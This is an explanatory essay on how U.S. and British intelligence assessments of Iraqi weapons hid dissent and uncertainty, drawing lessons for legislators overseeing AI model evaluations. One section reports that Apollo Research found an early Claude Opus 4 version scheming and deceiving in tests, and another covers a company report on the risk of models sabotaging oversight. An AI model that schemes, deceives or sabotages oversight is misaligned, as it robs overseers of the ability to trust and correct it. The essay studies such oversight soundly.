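In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq wanted 60,000 tubes made of 7075-T6, a very strong aluminium alloy. The purchase was illegal whatever the tubes were for, because United Nations resolutions banned Iraq from importing such tubes.

The CIA thought the tubes were for gas centrifuges. A centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed inside a tube, called a rotor, to separate out the form of uranium that a bomb needs. Rotors have to be strong enough to survive the speed, and an enrichment plant needs thousands of them. On 10 April 2001 the CIA wrote that the tubes had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program", relying largely on the work of one centrifuge analyst.

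The Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear laboratories and has its own intelligence office, disagreed the next day. Its analysts thought the tubes were more likely meant for a conventional weapon, although they could not yet name one that fitted. By 9 May they had identified an 81-millimetre rocket that Iraq had been making for years from similar tubes at a state factory called Nasser. Iraq had held 160,000 of those tubes in 1989.

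Both sides agreed that someone could turn the tubes into rotors with enough work. In July 2001 the CIA went further and wrote that their dimensions "match" a centrifuge by the engineer Gernot Zippe. The measurements, in millimetres, do not bear this out:

| | Length | Inside diameter | Outside diameter | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes Iraq tried to buy in 2001–02 | 900 | 74.4 | 81 | 3.3 |
| Rocket tubes Iraq declared to inspectors in 1996 | 900 | 74.4 | 81 | 3.3 |
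| Zippe's closest rotor | 332 | 74.2 | 76.2 | 1 |
| Rotor of an older design, by Jesse Beams | about 900 | 69.85 | 76.2 | 3.175 |

Only the inside diameter of the tubes is close to that of Zippe's rotor. A wall three times as thick makes the rotor about three times as heavy, and Iraq would have had to design a new way of suspending it. The tubes match the Beams rotor more closely, but Iraq had tried that design in the 1980s and given it up, and nobody had used it in a working enrichment plant. The chart in the estimate left out the rocket tubes and put Zippe's wall at 2.8 millimetres. Energy Department analysts asked Zippe, who said his walls were never thicker than one millimetre.

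The CIA's other arguments went into the estimate. Senate staff later checked them with analysts, inspectors and the engineers who design American rockets.

| Argument for centrifuges | What weakened it |
|---|---|
| Iraq specified the tubes more exactly than a rocket requires | The rocket engineers agreed, but said that inexperienced designers tend to do this. The tubes were still less exact than a rotor should be |
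| The alloy was too expensive for rockets | The engineers called it the usual choice for cheap rockets |
| Iraq agreed to pay up to $17.50 a tube | It usually negotiated $15 or $16, and an American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for something similar |
| Iraq bought through middlemen | It could not import the tubes openly for any purpose |
| Saddam Hussein was following the purchase | Only one report said so, and it did not say why |
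| Iraq tested the tubes under internal pressure | This is a normal test for rocket casings but not for rotors |

Iraq also did not seem to be buying the other parts it would need for centrifuges. To build 32,000 centrifuges, it would have needed 64,000 end caps and as many bearings, and no report showed it looking for any. The Energy Department calculated that Iraq would have to run at least 12,000 centrifuges made from these tubes to produce enough uranium for one bomb a year. One of its analysts at first thought "we should just give them the tubes" if Iraq really meant to try this.

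The rocket explanation also had a weak point, because nobody knew why Iraq wanted such precisely made tubes for a simple weapon. In early 2003, an Iraqi engineer told inspectors that his ministry had ordered him to improve the rocket without changing its design much, so he could only tighten the tolerances. The inspectors traced the paperwork and found that each change he had sent to the ministry led to a matching request to suppliers. The CIA still rejected their conclusion that the tubes were for rockets. According to the WMD Commission, the Iraq Survey Group also concluded after the war that rockets were the best explanation.

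### Second opinions from the same source

The CIA looked for support outside its own staff, but in ways that made disagreement unlikely. On 16 September 2002, a week before the first draft of the estimate went out, it gave a team of contractors a stack of its own reports on the tubes. The contractors did not speak to the Energy Department. Their paper, delivered the next day, concluded that the tubes suited centrifuges and seemed wrong for rockets.

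The estimate also cited the official American experts on ground weapons, at the National Ground Intelligence Center, who thought the tubes "highly unlikely" to be for rockets. The centre's analyst did not know about the Medusa, an Italian rocket that Iraq was copying and that uses tubes of the same alloy and size. He had not read the Energy Department's papers either, and had heard about its position from the CIA and the DIA, which both strongly disagreed with it.

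The CIA also had engineers spin the tubes to see if they would hold. The estimate reported that one had reached 60,000 revolutions a minute. In January 2003 the CIA reported that another had run for two hours at 90,000, the operating speed for this kind of centrifuge. The CIA corrected that report in May, after the Energy Department asked questions. In 31 tests, only one tube had run at 90,000 without visible damage, for 65 minutes.

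Three other tubes were spun faster and deformed, failing between 96,000 and 100,100 revolutions a minute. The Energy Department's analysts thought a usable rotor should survive 108,000, about 20% above its operating speed, because it has to run continuously for years. When Senate staff asked why the CIA had not involved the government's nuclear experts, its centrifuge analyst replied, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove". The full results came too late for Congress, but a member could have asked in October 2002 who had run the test and whether the dissenting analysts had seen the data.

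### What "most agencies" meant

The key judgments said that "most agencies" considered the tubes and other purchases compelling evidence of a nuclear programme. The majority consisted of the CIA, the DIA and two agencies that collected intelligence but did not analyse evidence from all sources. Those two were the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the agency that handled satellite images. Of the four agencies that did analyse evidence from all sources, the CIA and the DIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, and the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought they probably were not.

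Even a count of two against two overstates how independent the opinions were. The State Department's analysts agreed with the Energy Department's technical work, and the DIA had found the CIA's presentation "very compelling". In effect, there were two technical analyses, one of them by the agency with the centrifuge experts. A legislator would have learned more by asking who had done the engineering than by counting agencies.

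Deferring to the official experts would not have been safe either, because the ground-weapons centre, the official authority on rockets, was wrong. Its analyst had not looked at the evidence for the other explanation, while the Energy Department's analysts had compared the tubes with both centrifuges and rockets.

The Energy Department's dissent was also easy to discount, because the department agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It relied on other signs, such as an attempt to buy equipment for making magnets and Saddam Hussein's meetings with nuclear scientists. Only the State Department's bureau rejected the conclusion. It thought that Iraq still wanted nuclear weapons, but that the evidence did not make "a compelling case" for a coordinated effort to get them. A senator might reasonably have seen one small bureau against everyone else. But the tubes were the CIA's main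 reason for its conclusion, so the Energy Department's doubts about them should have counted against that conclusion, even though the department accepted it.

Many policymakers heard only one side. Between July 2001 and July 2002 the CIA produced at least nine more papers on the tubes and sent most of them only to senior officials, so analysts at other agencies could not answer them. Until September 2002 Tenet did not know about the dispute, so he could have given the president only the CIA's view. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS, 2003), a private group that studies nuclear weapons, officials then spoke in public as if nobody disagreed. The institute publicised the opposition that September, and several government analysts told it they were under pressure to keep quiet.

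The dissents were in the classified estimate, but they were scattered and a reader had to piece them together. The Energy Department's dissent was a bracketed sentence in the key judgments, with a longer explanation further on. The State Department's doubts about African uranium ended up in the section on aluminum tubes by mistake, partly because the estimate was written in a rush. The department's intelligence bureau published its own full paper on the tubes on 9 October, the day before the House voted.

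### Dissenters who stayed silent or came too late

The Air Force, which had the main responsibility for analysing drones, argued in a footnote that Iraq's new ones were so small that they were probably for reconnaissance. No other agency signed the footnote. But after the war, analysts at the State Department, the DIA and even the CIA told Senate staff that they too had thought the drones had other uses.

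The other agencies had various reasons for not joining the Air Force's dissent. The State Department's analyst agreed with the Air Force but said he stayed silent because the process moved quickly and the footnote was already "out there". The DIA saw no need to join because the claim that the drones were mainly for biological attack appeared only in the key judgments, not in the body of the estimate. The CIA explained that reconnaissance fell outside the scope of an estimate on weapons of mass destruction. The DIA and the Army did join the Air Force's dissent on the drones in a later estimate, distributed in January 2003. An agency's absence from a dissent may therefore mean very little, and a legislator who finds a dissenting footnote should ask the other agencies directly whether they agree with it.

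Another objection came on the day the board met to approve the estimate, when a CIA analyst suggested removing the word "strongly" from the sentence about Iraq's attempt to buy mapping software. Her comment reached the officer in charge a few hours after the board had approved the text. He raised it with Tenet, who kept the wording.

In Britain, Brian Jones led the defence intelligence branch that analysed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. When he returned from leave on 18 September 2002, six days before the government published the September dossier, he found that his staff thought some of its claims were too strong. The next day he put his objections in writing. He thought Iraq had probably continued making chemical agent, but he had seen no intelligence that "shows" it. He also objected that the dossier, in claiming Iraq could deploy some weapons within 45 minutes, did not distinguish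 between chemical and biological ones.

His managers replied that a secret report justified the strong wording, but he was not allowed to read it. The report came from the source "on trial", whose reporting SIS withdrew the following July. SIS showed it only to a very small group of senior people, to protect a promising new source. The few experts in British intelligence who could have judged the report properly therefore never saw it, and the JIC did not know this.

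Butler's Committee of Privy Counsellors concluded that Jones had been right on both points. It accepted that senior officials may sometimes overrule specialists on details, but saw no good reason to have kept this report from the specialists. It also suggested giving defence analysts access to the counsellor who hears objections in confidence from intelligence agency staff. Jones later wrote a book, *Failing Intelligence*, about his attempts to register his doubts, which the Federation of American Scientists calls "mostly unsuccessful".

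When legislators are told that a claim rests on evidence they can't see, that is hard to dispute, and it is sometimes true. They can still ask whether any specialist in the subject has seen the evidence, and whether that specialist agrees with the claim.

### Noted dissents and agreed texts

*After the Butler Report* (Davis and Persbo, 2004), a paper for the think tank British American Security Information Council, links the small number of dissenting voices in Britain to the JIC's single agreed text. A senator who read the American estimate at least knew which department's experts to call about the tubes, but a British minister who read the dossier could not have learned from it that Jones existed.

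But an agreed text can be more accurate, because members who can't add a footnote have to get their doubts into wording that everyone accepts. This worked for the aluminium tubes. In March 2002 the JIC wrote that it had "no definitive intelligence" that they were for a nuclear programme. A footnote can let the majority leave a bad sentence unchanged. The American majority kept "compelling evidence" in its key judgments, partly because the minority could put its objections elsewhere.

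The weakness of the British method appeared when officials rewrote the material for the public. The dossier repeated the JIC's caution about the purpose of the tubes, but omitted that Iraq would have had to re-engineer them substantially before using them in centrifuges. Butler's committee thought this omission made the nuclear explanation look considerably stronger. The missing point was not attributed to a named dissenter, so outsiders had nobody to ask about it. The American footnotes named the departments that disagreed, but the public White Paper dropped those names.

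Drafters could combine the two methods by first looking for wording that everyone accepts, then letting anyone who still disagrees sign a dissent. The dissent would need to appear next to the claim it disputes and state which evidence the dissenters had seen.

### Group think and the "amen chorus"

In its third conclusion, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence blamed much of the failure on "group think". The psychologist Irving Janis used the term in the 1970s for how groups can reach bad decisions when members conform to what they believe the others think. The committee saw signs of it in the agencies, where analysts considered few alternatives, gathered evidence selectively and explained away what did not fit, and people came under pressure to conform or withhold criticism.

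The agencies had procedures to prevent this. A manager could set up a red team to try to break an argument, appoint a devil's advocate to argue the opposite case, or have two groups analyse the same evidence separately. Nobody used any of these to test the basic assumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes, and the committee found no sign that analysts, intelligence collectors or managers had made any effort to question it. The committee called the contractors' one-day study of the tubes an example of group think and did not count it as a challenge.

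Groupthink only partly explains the dispute over the tubes, in which experts argued openly for a year and a half. Even so, the dissenters agreed with the majority on a good deal. The Energy Department thought Iraq's nuclear programme was coming back, and Jones thought Iraq was probably making chemical agent. They challenged particular pieces of evidence but did not argue that Iraq might have disarmed.

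The vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, which produced the estimate, played down the lack of outside review. He told Senate staff that the involvement of four senior officers had amounted to a "virtual peer review", and that outside reviewers would have been "an amen chorus". He was probably right about chemical and biological weapons, since no agency seriously dissented from the biological section and foreign intelligence services also believed that Iraq had such weapons. But he was wrong about the tubes. The Pentagon's rocket engineers would have told a reviewer that the tubes were perfectly usable in rockets, but the CIA did not consult them until January 2003.

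### Whether an appointed critic helps

Davis and Persbo recommend using devil's advocates and having analysts present at least three interpretations of the evidence, with three arguments for and three against each. The usual objection to devil's advocates is that people easily ignore a critic whose job is to disagree. James Thomson, a former White House official, described an example in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). George Ball, a senior State Department official, had real doubts about the war, and his colleagues made him their resident devil's advocate. They invited him to speak from time to time and felt that they had heard the other side, while the war continued to escalate.

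*Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986) compared groups of business students working on the same case. Groups that used a devil's advocate or a structured debate made better recommendations than those that sought consensus, but members of the consensus groups were happier with their decisions. That may help explain why managers who could order a challenge often don't.

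*Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared role-players with people who really disagreed. Real dissenters prompted more original thinking, even when the role-player made similar arguments. One likely reason is that listeners know the role-player doesn't believe the arguments and can't be persuaded to change sides.

There is less evidence about working intelligence analysts, and it is not very encouraging. In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested a popular method that requires an analyst to list several explanations and check every piece of evidence against each one. They randomly assigned 50 analysts to use the method or not. Those assigned to use it often skipped steps. The results on bias were mixed, and the method may even have made judgements less consistent.

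These were small studies of artificial tasks, so they can't show what would have happened in 2002. They do suggest that real dissenters should be sought before a critic is appointed. The government already had some dissenters on the tubes, and it needed to bring them together with the CIA's analysts under an impartial chair long before the estimate. There was no comparable group on chemical and biological weapons, so an appointed critic was the best anyone could have done.

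### Outside objections to AI assessments

Many experts dissent from AI capability forecasts, but there is no standard place to record their views. In four cases from 2025 and 2026, each objection came through a different channel.

Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The model schemed and deceived so often in its tests that Apollo advised against deploying that version, even inside the company. Anthropic published this advice in the technical report released with the final model that May. It said it had seen similar problems itself and believed further training had largely fixed them. The dissent was attributed by name, in the American style, but it concerned a version that Anthropic did not release. A legislator would need to ask whether Apollo had tested the final version and changed its advice.

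The second case concerned o3's score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2024 OpenAI said the model could solve more than 25% of them. Epoch AI, which had built the test with OpenAI's funding, tried the released model in April 2025 and got about 10%. Both figures could be right, because the released model was not identical to the one OpenAI had previewed, and Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might also have used more computing power or a different selection of problems. Epoch AI published its own result, so OpenAI could not soften it, but by then people could have been relying on the first figure for four months.

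Anthropic invited disagreement in the third case. In October 2025 it published a trial report on the risk that its models might sabotage work or oversight, and judged that risk very low but not zero. METR read an unredacted copy and published its own review, agreeing with the conclusion but not with every argument for it. This is the most useful kind of dissent for a legislator, because METR had seen the same evidence and chose its own words. The review still depended on Anthropic's willingness to share the unredacted report.

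MCNAIR had no such access for its 2026 review of Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos 5.1. It published its criticism separately, after the decision, so anyone who read only Anthropic's report would have missed it.

The objections from Apollo and METR reached the company while it could still make changes, but the other two reached mainly the public. In all four cases, a member of Congress would have needed to search for the objection or have staff who already followed the subject. A legislature could require developers to attach any written objection from an outside evaluator, unedited, to the assessment they submit, with a note stating which version the evaluator tested and what the evaluator was not allowed to see.

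### How two expert panels handle disagreement

The *International AI Safety Report*, first published in January 2025, is the nearest thing to a joint international assessment of AI. Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired about 100 experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. They tried to describe what scientists disagree about as well as what they know. For example, they wrote that some experts think people losing control of AI within several years is implausible, some think it is likely, and others see a modest risk that deserves attention because it would be so serious.

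This is closer to the JIC's method than to an American footnote. It prevents false unanimity, and governments with different policies can accept the text. But a legislator cannot tell whether "some" means three people or three hundred, who they are, or whether they have studied the question. From a sentence like this about the tubes, a reader would have learned that some experts favoured the rocket explanation, but not that they included most of the government's centrifuge specialists.

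The European Union's AI Act gives its experts a more specific power. It sets up a scientific panel of independent specialists, who must declare their interests publicly and may not take instructions from anyone. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the Union, or that it belongs in the stricter "systemic risk" category, it can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The alert must include reasons. The Commission can then demand information, evaluate the model or place it in the stricter category, even if the developer disagrees.

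Jones had nothing like this in 2002. His memorandum went to his own managers, who could reply and take no further action. An alert goes to an office with legal powers, although the office can still decide that no action is necessary.

The alert expresses the panel's disagreement with a developer, but the panel's members may also disagree among themselves. A minority might think an alert is unjustified, or that the panel should have sent one when it didn't. The second kind of dissent is more likely to go unrecorded, since there may be no document to attach it to. Members of the European Parliament who question the panel should therefore ask about both the alerts it sent and those it considered but rejected.

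## Comparing the public version with the full assessment

Most people can read only the published version of a classified assessment, which in October 2002 was the White Paper. Its key judgments follow the estimate's so closely that the two can be compared line by line, as the Senate committee did on one page of its 2004 report. Most of the public wording sounds more certain than the classified wording.

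### From the estimate to the White Paper

The White Paper began as a separate project from the estimate. In May 2002, after a meeting at the White House, the CIA's deputy director wanted a public paper on Iraqi weapons. An analyst finished an early draft that month, but nobody had set a deadline and the work continued on and off all summer. In September the officer in charge decided the draft needed proper key judgments. The estimate was already under way, so his staff declassified its key judgments and put them at the front. The paper then also served as the unclassified summary that senators had asked for. Prados, in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, cites a July 2002 draft as evidence of an early effort to win public support for an invasion. But the early start does not explain the missing caveats, because the drafters took the key judgments from the estimate.

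| Subject | Classified estimate | White Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological programme | "We judge that all key aspects" are active | "All key aspects" are active |
| Chemical stockpile | "Although we have little specific information", probably at least 100 metric tons and possibly 500 | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Concealment | "We are seeing only a portion of Iraq's WMD efforts" | "Baghdad hides large portions of Iraq's WMD efforts" |
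| Drone | "Probably intended to deliver biological warfare agents", with an Air Force footnote disagreeing | Most analysts think this is probably its purpose; no footnote |
| Ways to deliver biological agents | Bombs, missiles, aerial sprayers and covert operatives | The same list, "including potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |

Deleting "we judge" presented an opinion about the biological programme as a fact. The words cut from the stockpile sentence mattered more, because without them readers could not tell that the tonnage was not much better than a guess. In the sentence on concealment, the analysts had described the limits of what they could see, and the drafters changed this to a statement about what Iraq was doing.

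A few changes made the White Paper more cautious than the estimate. The estimate called Iraq's attempts to buy the aluminium tubes and other equipment "compelling evidence" of a nuclear effort, while the White Paper called the tubes only "of significant concern". The words "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons" appear in both texts, in sentences that are almost identical. A legislator who compared the two would have found nothing wrong with this claim, the most important one, because the agencies had already overstated it in the classified version.

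The officer in charge told Senate staff that he had removed "we" for reasons of style. He did not know whether the paper would carry the agencies' name, and without a named author nobody could tell who "we" were. He also thought the heading "key judgments" made it clear that everything below it was an assessment. His account is believable, since he had sent the analyst a note about this in May, months before anyone asked for the estimate. But he could have kept the doubt without the pronoun. A 1998 White Paper on the same subject used "we" only once and still included the phrases "Iraq probably" and "the evidence strongly suggests". The drafters could have written that there was little specific information on the stockpile.

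Officials gave a security reason for hiding the dispute over the tubes. The council that produced the estimate left disagreements between agencies out of public papers because they might give the country concerned a plausible cover story. If Iraq learned that an American agency believed the tubes were for rockets, it could claim the same, even if that was a lie.

That worry is sensible in general, but it was a weak reason in this case. Iraq had declared rocket tubes of exactly the same dimensions to inspectors in 1996, so it already had this explanation for the tubes. The drafters also disclosed most of it by writing that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons. They withheld the fact that these specialists included the government's own nuclear experts, which would have helped American readers far more than Iraq.

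The phrase about the homeland had a basis in a different passage of the estimate, where the agencies wrote that Iraq would attempt attacks on the United States if it feared that an attack threatening the regime's survival was imminent or unavoidable, or possibly for revenge. Officials left that passage out of the White Paper because they had low confidence in it and did not want to show Saddam Hussein what they thought he was thinking. The public therefore read that Iraq might strike the United States, but not that the most likely reason would be an American invasion, which members were about to vote on authorising.

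The Senate committee found that the agencies had misrepresented their judgements to the public by leaving the caveats out of the White Paper (Conclusion 85). It also criticised them for not naming the dissenting agencies, which were widely regarded as the main experts on tubes and drones (Conclusion 86). The committee found that the White Paper's description of the threat to the United States was inconsistent with the classified estimate (Conclusion 87).

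### The warnings missing from the September dossier

The British dossier is harder to compare with its sources, because its drafters combined several JIC papers with newer intelligence. Butler's Committee of Privy Counsellors printed long extracts from the dossier and the JIC papers side by side so readers could judge for themselves. It found that most of the dossier's individual statements were fair, but that the drafters had left out the JIC's warnings about how little intelligence there was.

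In March 2002 the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) called its intelligence on Iraq's weapons "sporadic and patchy". In August it wrote that it knew little about Iraq's chemical and biological work since late 1998, and on 9 September it wrote that "intelligence remains limited". The public dossier said that intelligence "cannot tell us about everything" but gave "a fuller picture", and that the government had to leave out some detail to protect sources. Butler's committee thought readers might take this to mean that the government had firmer evidence it could not print. Blair told the Commons that the intelligence picture was "extensive, detailed and authoritative".

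The JIC had written its paper of 9 September to help military planners, who needed to know how Iraq might use chemical and biological weapons if attacked. Planners have to prepare for bad cases, so a cautious author will assume that the enemy has the weapons. The drafters shortened these judgements for the dossier, where they read as a description of what Iraq had.

The JIC was also partly to blame. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Iraqi Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003), written by members of Parliament with access to secret papers, points out that the JIC put its warnings in the body of the 9 September paper rather than in the key judgements. Experienced officials would have found them, but a hurried minister might have missed them.

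The foreword made it harder still to tell intelligence from argument. Blair's communications director, Alastair Campbell, drafted it for Blair to sign. The JIC's chairman, John Scarlett, checked the facts but regarded the foreword as a policy statement. The first draft acknowledged that Saddam Hussein could not launch a nuclear attack on London, but the published version omitted this. Blair also called Iraq "a current and serious threat to the UK national interest". Chilcot's inquiry later found that this was Blair's belief, not the JIC's view, according to The Conversation's *Chilcot scolds Britain's intelligence community for its role in the Iraq war*. The public had little reason to suspect that the two differed, since ministers had presented the whole document as based on the JIC's work.

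### The 45-minute claim

The dossier's most famous claim came from a secret report that SIS issued on 30 August 2002. The report quoted a senior Iraqi officer on how long it took to move chemical and biological munitions into place for an attack.

| Date in 2002 | Text | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| 30 August | SIS report | 20 minutes on average, 45 at most |
| 5 September | Draft JIC paper | Munitions "from forward-deployed storage sites" could be ready "within 45 minutes" |
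| 9 September | Final JIC paper | Munitions "could be with military units and ready for firing within 20–45 minutes" |
| 24 September | Dossier, main text | The Iraqi military "are able to deploy these weapons within 45 minutes" |
| 24 September | Blair's foreword | Iraqi planning "allows for some of the WMD to be ready within 45 minutes" |

The JIC's drafters did not know which munitions the officer meant, or where they would be moved from and to. They thought he was probably talking about battlefield munitions, such as artillery shells, going from stores near the front to the units that would fire them. The phrase "forward-deployed storage sites" in their draft hinted at this. SIS and the defence intelligence staff advised them to take it out because it was not in the original report. The advisers were right that the phrase was an inference, but it was also the only clue to what the claim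 was about. The drafters could have kept it and labelled it as their interpretation.

The dossier's readers could not tell whether the 45-minute claim referred to artillery shells or ballistic missiles. Forty-five minutes is unremarkable for shells, and Butler's committee noted that a well-organised army might hope to be faster, but for missiles it would have been surprising and much more alarming. Readers were also told that Iraq had missiles able to reach Cyprus. On the morning of publication, a speaker on the BBC's *Today* programme mentioned the 45 minutes and the British bases on Cyprus in the same sentence, and some newspapers took the claim to be about missiles. Blair later said that he had not known until after the war that it referred to battlefield weapons.

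The claim also became more prominent without any new evidence, appearing twice in the draft of 10 September and four times in the published dossier. The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Decision to go to War in Iraq* (2003) concluded that it did not deserve this prominence because it came from a single, uncorroborated source. The Intelligence and Security Committee was more concerned about the missing context, and pointed out that some of Britain's best Cold War intelligence had also come from single sources. Its criticism is more useful here, because even a reliable officer's report would have misled the public if they thought he meant missiles. SIS later doubted one of the links in the reporting chain.

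A witness suggested to Butler's committee that the JIC should have attributed the claim to a source and stated that the weapons, the agents and the context were unclear, which would have taken one sentence. A legislator who compared the dossier only with the JIC's final paper would have noticed that "could be" had become "are able to". She would not have noticed that the context was missing, because it had already been dropped by 9 September. To discover that, she would have had to see the original report and ask the analysts what they thought it meant.

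### What AI companies publish and withhold

An AI company usually reports its tests of a new model in a system card, but the company decides what to include. It can reasonably withhold the questions from a test of weapons knowledge because they might help someone build a weapon. That doesn't justify withholding how many people took part, how long they had or how close the company thinks the model is to a capability threshold. Readers can lose sight of doubt even in an open document, as with Anthropic's biology judgements, where the summary for one model left out the uncertainty about the previous one.

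Anthropic has been both open and secretive about cryptography within a few months, for different reasons. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks in detail. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other improved on earlier attacks against a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk.

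The findings the companies disclosed in December were more sensitive. In a joint statement on the 5th, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". They said they had told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and were withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They added that there was no immediate threat to the public, and that the weaknesses did not affect the government's new standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

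Secrecy is much better justified here than it was for the White Paper's caveats, because anyone who learned the method could try to use it before banks, companies and governments had replaced the vulnerable systems. But outsiders cannot check how serious the problem is, and "not an immediate threat" could mean that they have one year or ten. The best public clue is that the companies have moved the deadline for replacing their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, an expensive change that suggests they take the danger seriously.

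*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a confusing week for the public. On Monday, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption, but independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. On Wednesday, the National Security Agency (NSA) called for faster upgrades to encryption because of private warnings from AI companies, yet the same day it and other officials denied that there was an "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrencies fell sharply, and even security experts could not tell how worried to be. On Saturday, the companies explained that the weaknesses they had reported to the government were unrelated to Anthropic's recent published work. As with the 45-minute claim, people had heard something alarming without learning what it referred to. The companies could have cleared that up earlier without revealing anything about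 their methods.

### The unpublished testing framework

The US government's secrecy about its own AI tests is harder to defend. In June 2026 President Trump ordered voluntary reviews of AI models. Officials completed the framework for these reviews at the end of July but have not published it. In August an official told The Next Web that the government had classified the benchmarks for hacking skills and the threshold that determines which models it will review. The framework itself was not classified, but the official said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

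Some of the framework's contents leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art", and it excludes open models. A legislator might reasonably want to debate that exclusion, since open models cannot be recalled once people have downloaded them, but she cannot do so properly while the text is secret.

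The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials declined to hand over the main documents, despite an agreement with the group in September. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), they found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page. One of the records is the seven-page framework itself. The exemptions officials claimed for it include the one for classified information. That does not fit easily with the official's account in August, unless the framework has since been classified or contains the secret threshold.

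A developer that knew the test questions could train a model to pass them, which is a good reason to keep some of the tests secret. That reason does not apply to who runs the tests, what kinds of risk they cover, or what happens when a model does badly. The secrecy may also weaken the reviews. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported fears that companies left out of the briefings would not volunteer for reviews they knew so little about.

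In June, officials also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing unit, to pause its public reports on models while they put Trump's order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited The Wall Street Journal. In 2002 the public at least had a White Paper that could later be compared with the estimate. If officials tell Congress that a model has passed their review, there may be no public text to compare with the full review.

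### How a legislature can check without publishing

In 2003 two British parliamentary committees examined the same dossier with very different access. The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee asked for the JIC's papers, and ministers refused, though the Foreign Secretary read the committee some extracts in private. It reported in July that the dossier's claims were "in all probability well founded" on the intelligence of the time, but said it could not know whether that intelligence was faulty or misinterpreted.

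The Intelligence and Security Committee reported two months later. Its members work under the Official Secrets Act, and they had received 93 JIC papers and drafts of the dossier, so they could follow the 45-minute claim from one draft to the next. They published what they found without exposing the source, and asterisks in their report show where the government removed secret material.

Even with access to the full assessment, the cleared committee accepted that there was "convincing intelligence" of active weapons programmes, because it was mainly checking whether officials had reported the intelligence faithfully. The Ministry of Defence at first did not tell it that two intelligence staff had put their objections in writing. A committee should therefore ask for written objections rather than rely on officials to mention them. The Foreign Affairs Committee also complained that the prime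 minister appointed the cleared committee, which met entirely in private. A legislature can reduce that problem by choosing the cleared members itself.

The check also has to come before the decision. The Intelligence and Security Committee's chair saw a draft of the dossier five days before publication, but the committee did not request the full set of JIC papers until May 2003, after the invasion. In Washington, cleared staff could have made the Senate's one-page comparison in the six days between the White Paper's release and the House vote.

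For a review like this, officials could put each public sentence next to the classified one and give a reason for every change. Cleared staff would then check that the public version is no more certain than the original, though it can be vaguer. They might accept replacing a range of 100 to 500 tons with "a few hundred", but not deleting the admission that there was little information. If officials object that this admission shows an enemy how little they know, they can write instead that Iraq "may" have a stockpile. If they have to remove a dissent, they can mark the omission, as the British committee did with its asterisks.

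A legislature could also ask the assessors to sign a statement that the summary is faithful. Britain introduced something similar in 2003, when the government agreed that the JIC's chairman would clear any intelligence it published. But the chairman's signature would not have stopped the September dossier, because Scarlett had full control of the text and was "wholly content" with it, as were the other members of the JIC. It would be better if the specialists who wrote the full assessment also signed, and if the statement confirmed that nobody had removed a caveat, hidden a disagreement or left out what a claim referred to. Brian Jones could hardly have signed such a statement, because he had objected to the dossier in writing.

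Butler's committee preferred that in future ministers publish a document in their own name, after the JIC had approved the intelligence in it. This would keep the JIC out of political arguments. Another option was for the JIC to publish its own assessment with all its usual caveats and leave the policy case to others, though the committee acknowledged that this might be less persuasive. That is an advantage for a legislator who has to vote, because she can see what the assessors think before ministers argue for a policy.

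For AI, an outside evaluator can do some of this comparison, as METR did with Anthropic's sabotage report. A legislature could require such a review of any system card it relies on. Officials could give Congress the unclassified parts of the government's testing framework now, without any special arrangement, and explain the secret threshold in a closed session.

Cryptography allows an even better check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a complete attack, like the one on HAWK, is easy to verify because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. If a company wants to keep its code private, a government expert could choose a test key, and the company could break it and return the answer. The expert would learn that the attack works without learning how. This would not help with an attack that is faster than earlier ones but still too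 slow to carry out. The expert would then need to read the proof, and even if a computer has checked it, somebody has to make sure that the theorem matches the company's claim.

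## Reading the assessment and voting on it

In October 2002, members of Congress could read the classified estimate themselves instead of relying on the White Paper. The agencies printed it on 1 October, nine days before the House voted. It was 92 pages long and kept in a vault, where it was "available to any member who showed up", according to The Washington Post (2004). Aides with security clearances could read it too.

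Most members relied on summaries, staff memos and top-secret briefings by Colin Powell, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and George Tenet. Senator John Kerry, who voted for the war, later said he had skipped the full estimate because he "got it from them straight". But the briefers either wanted the resolution to pass or worked for a president who did. Someone at a briefing also cannot notice a dissent that the briefer leaves out.

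### How many members read it

In April 2004 The Washington Post, citing several congressional aides responsible for guarding the estimate, reported that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read past its five-page summary. Brooks Jackson's *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*, written for FactCheck.org, quotes the Post's report.

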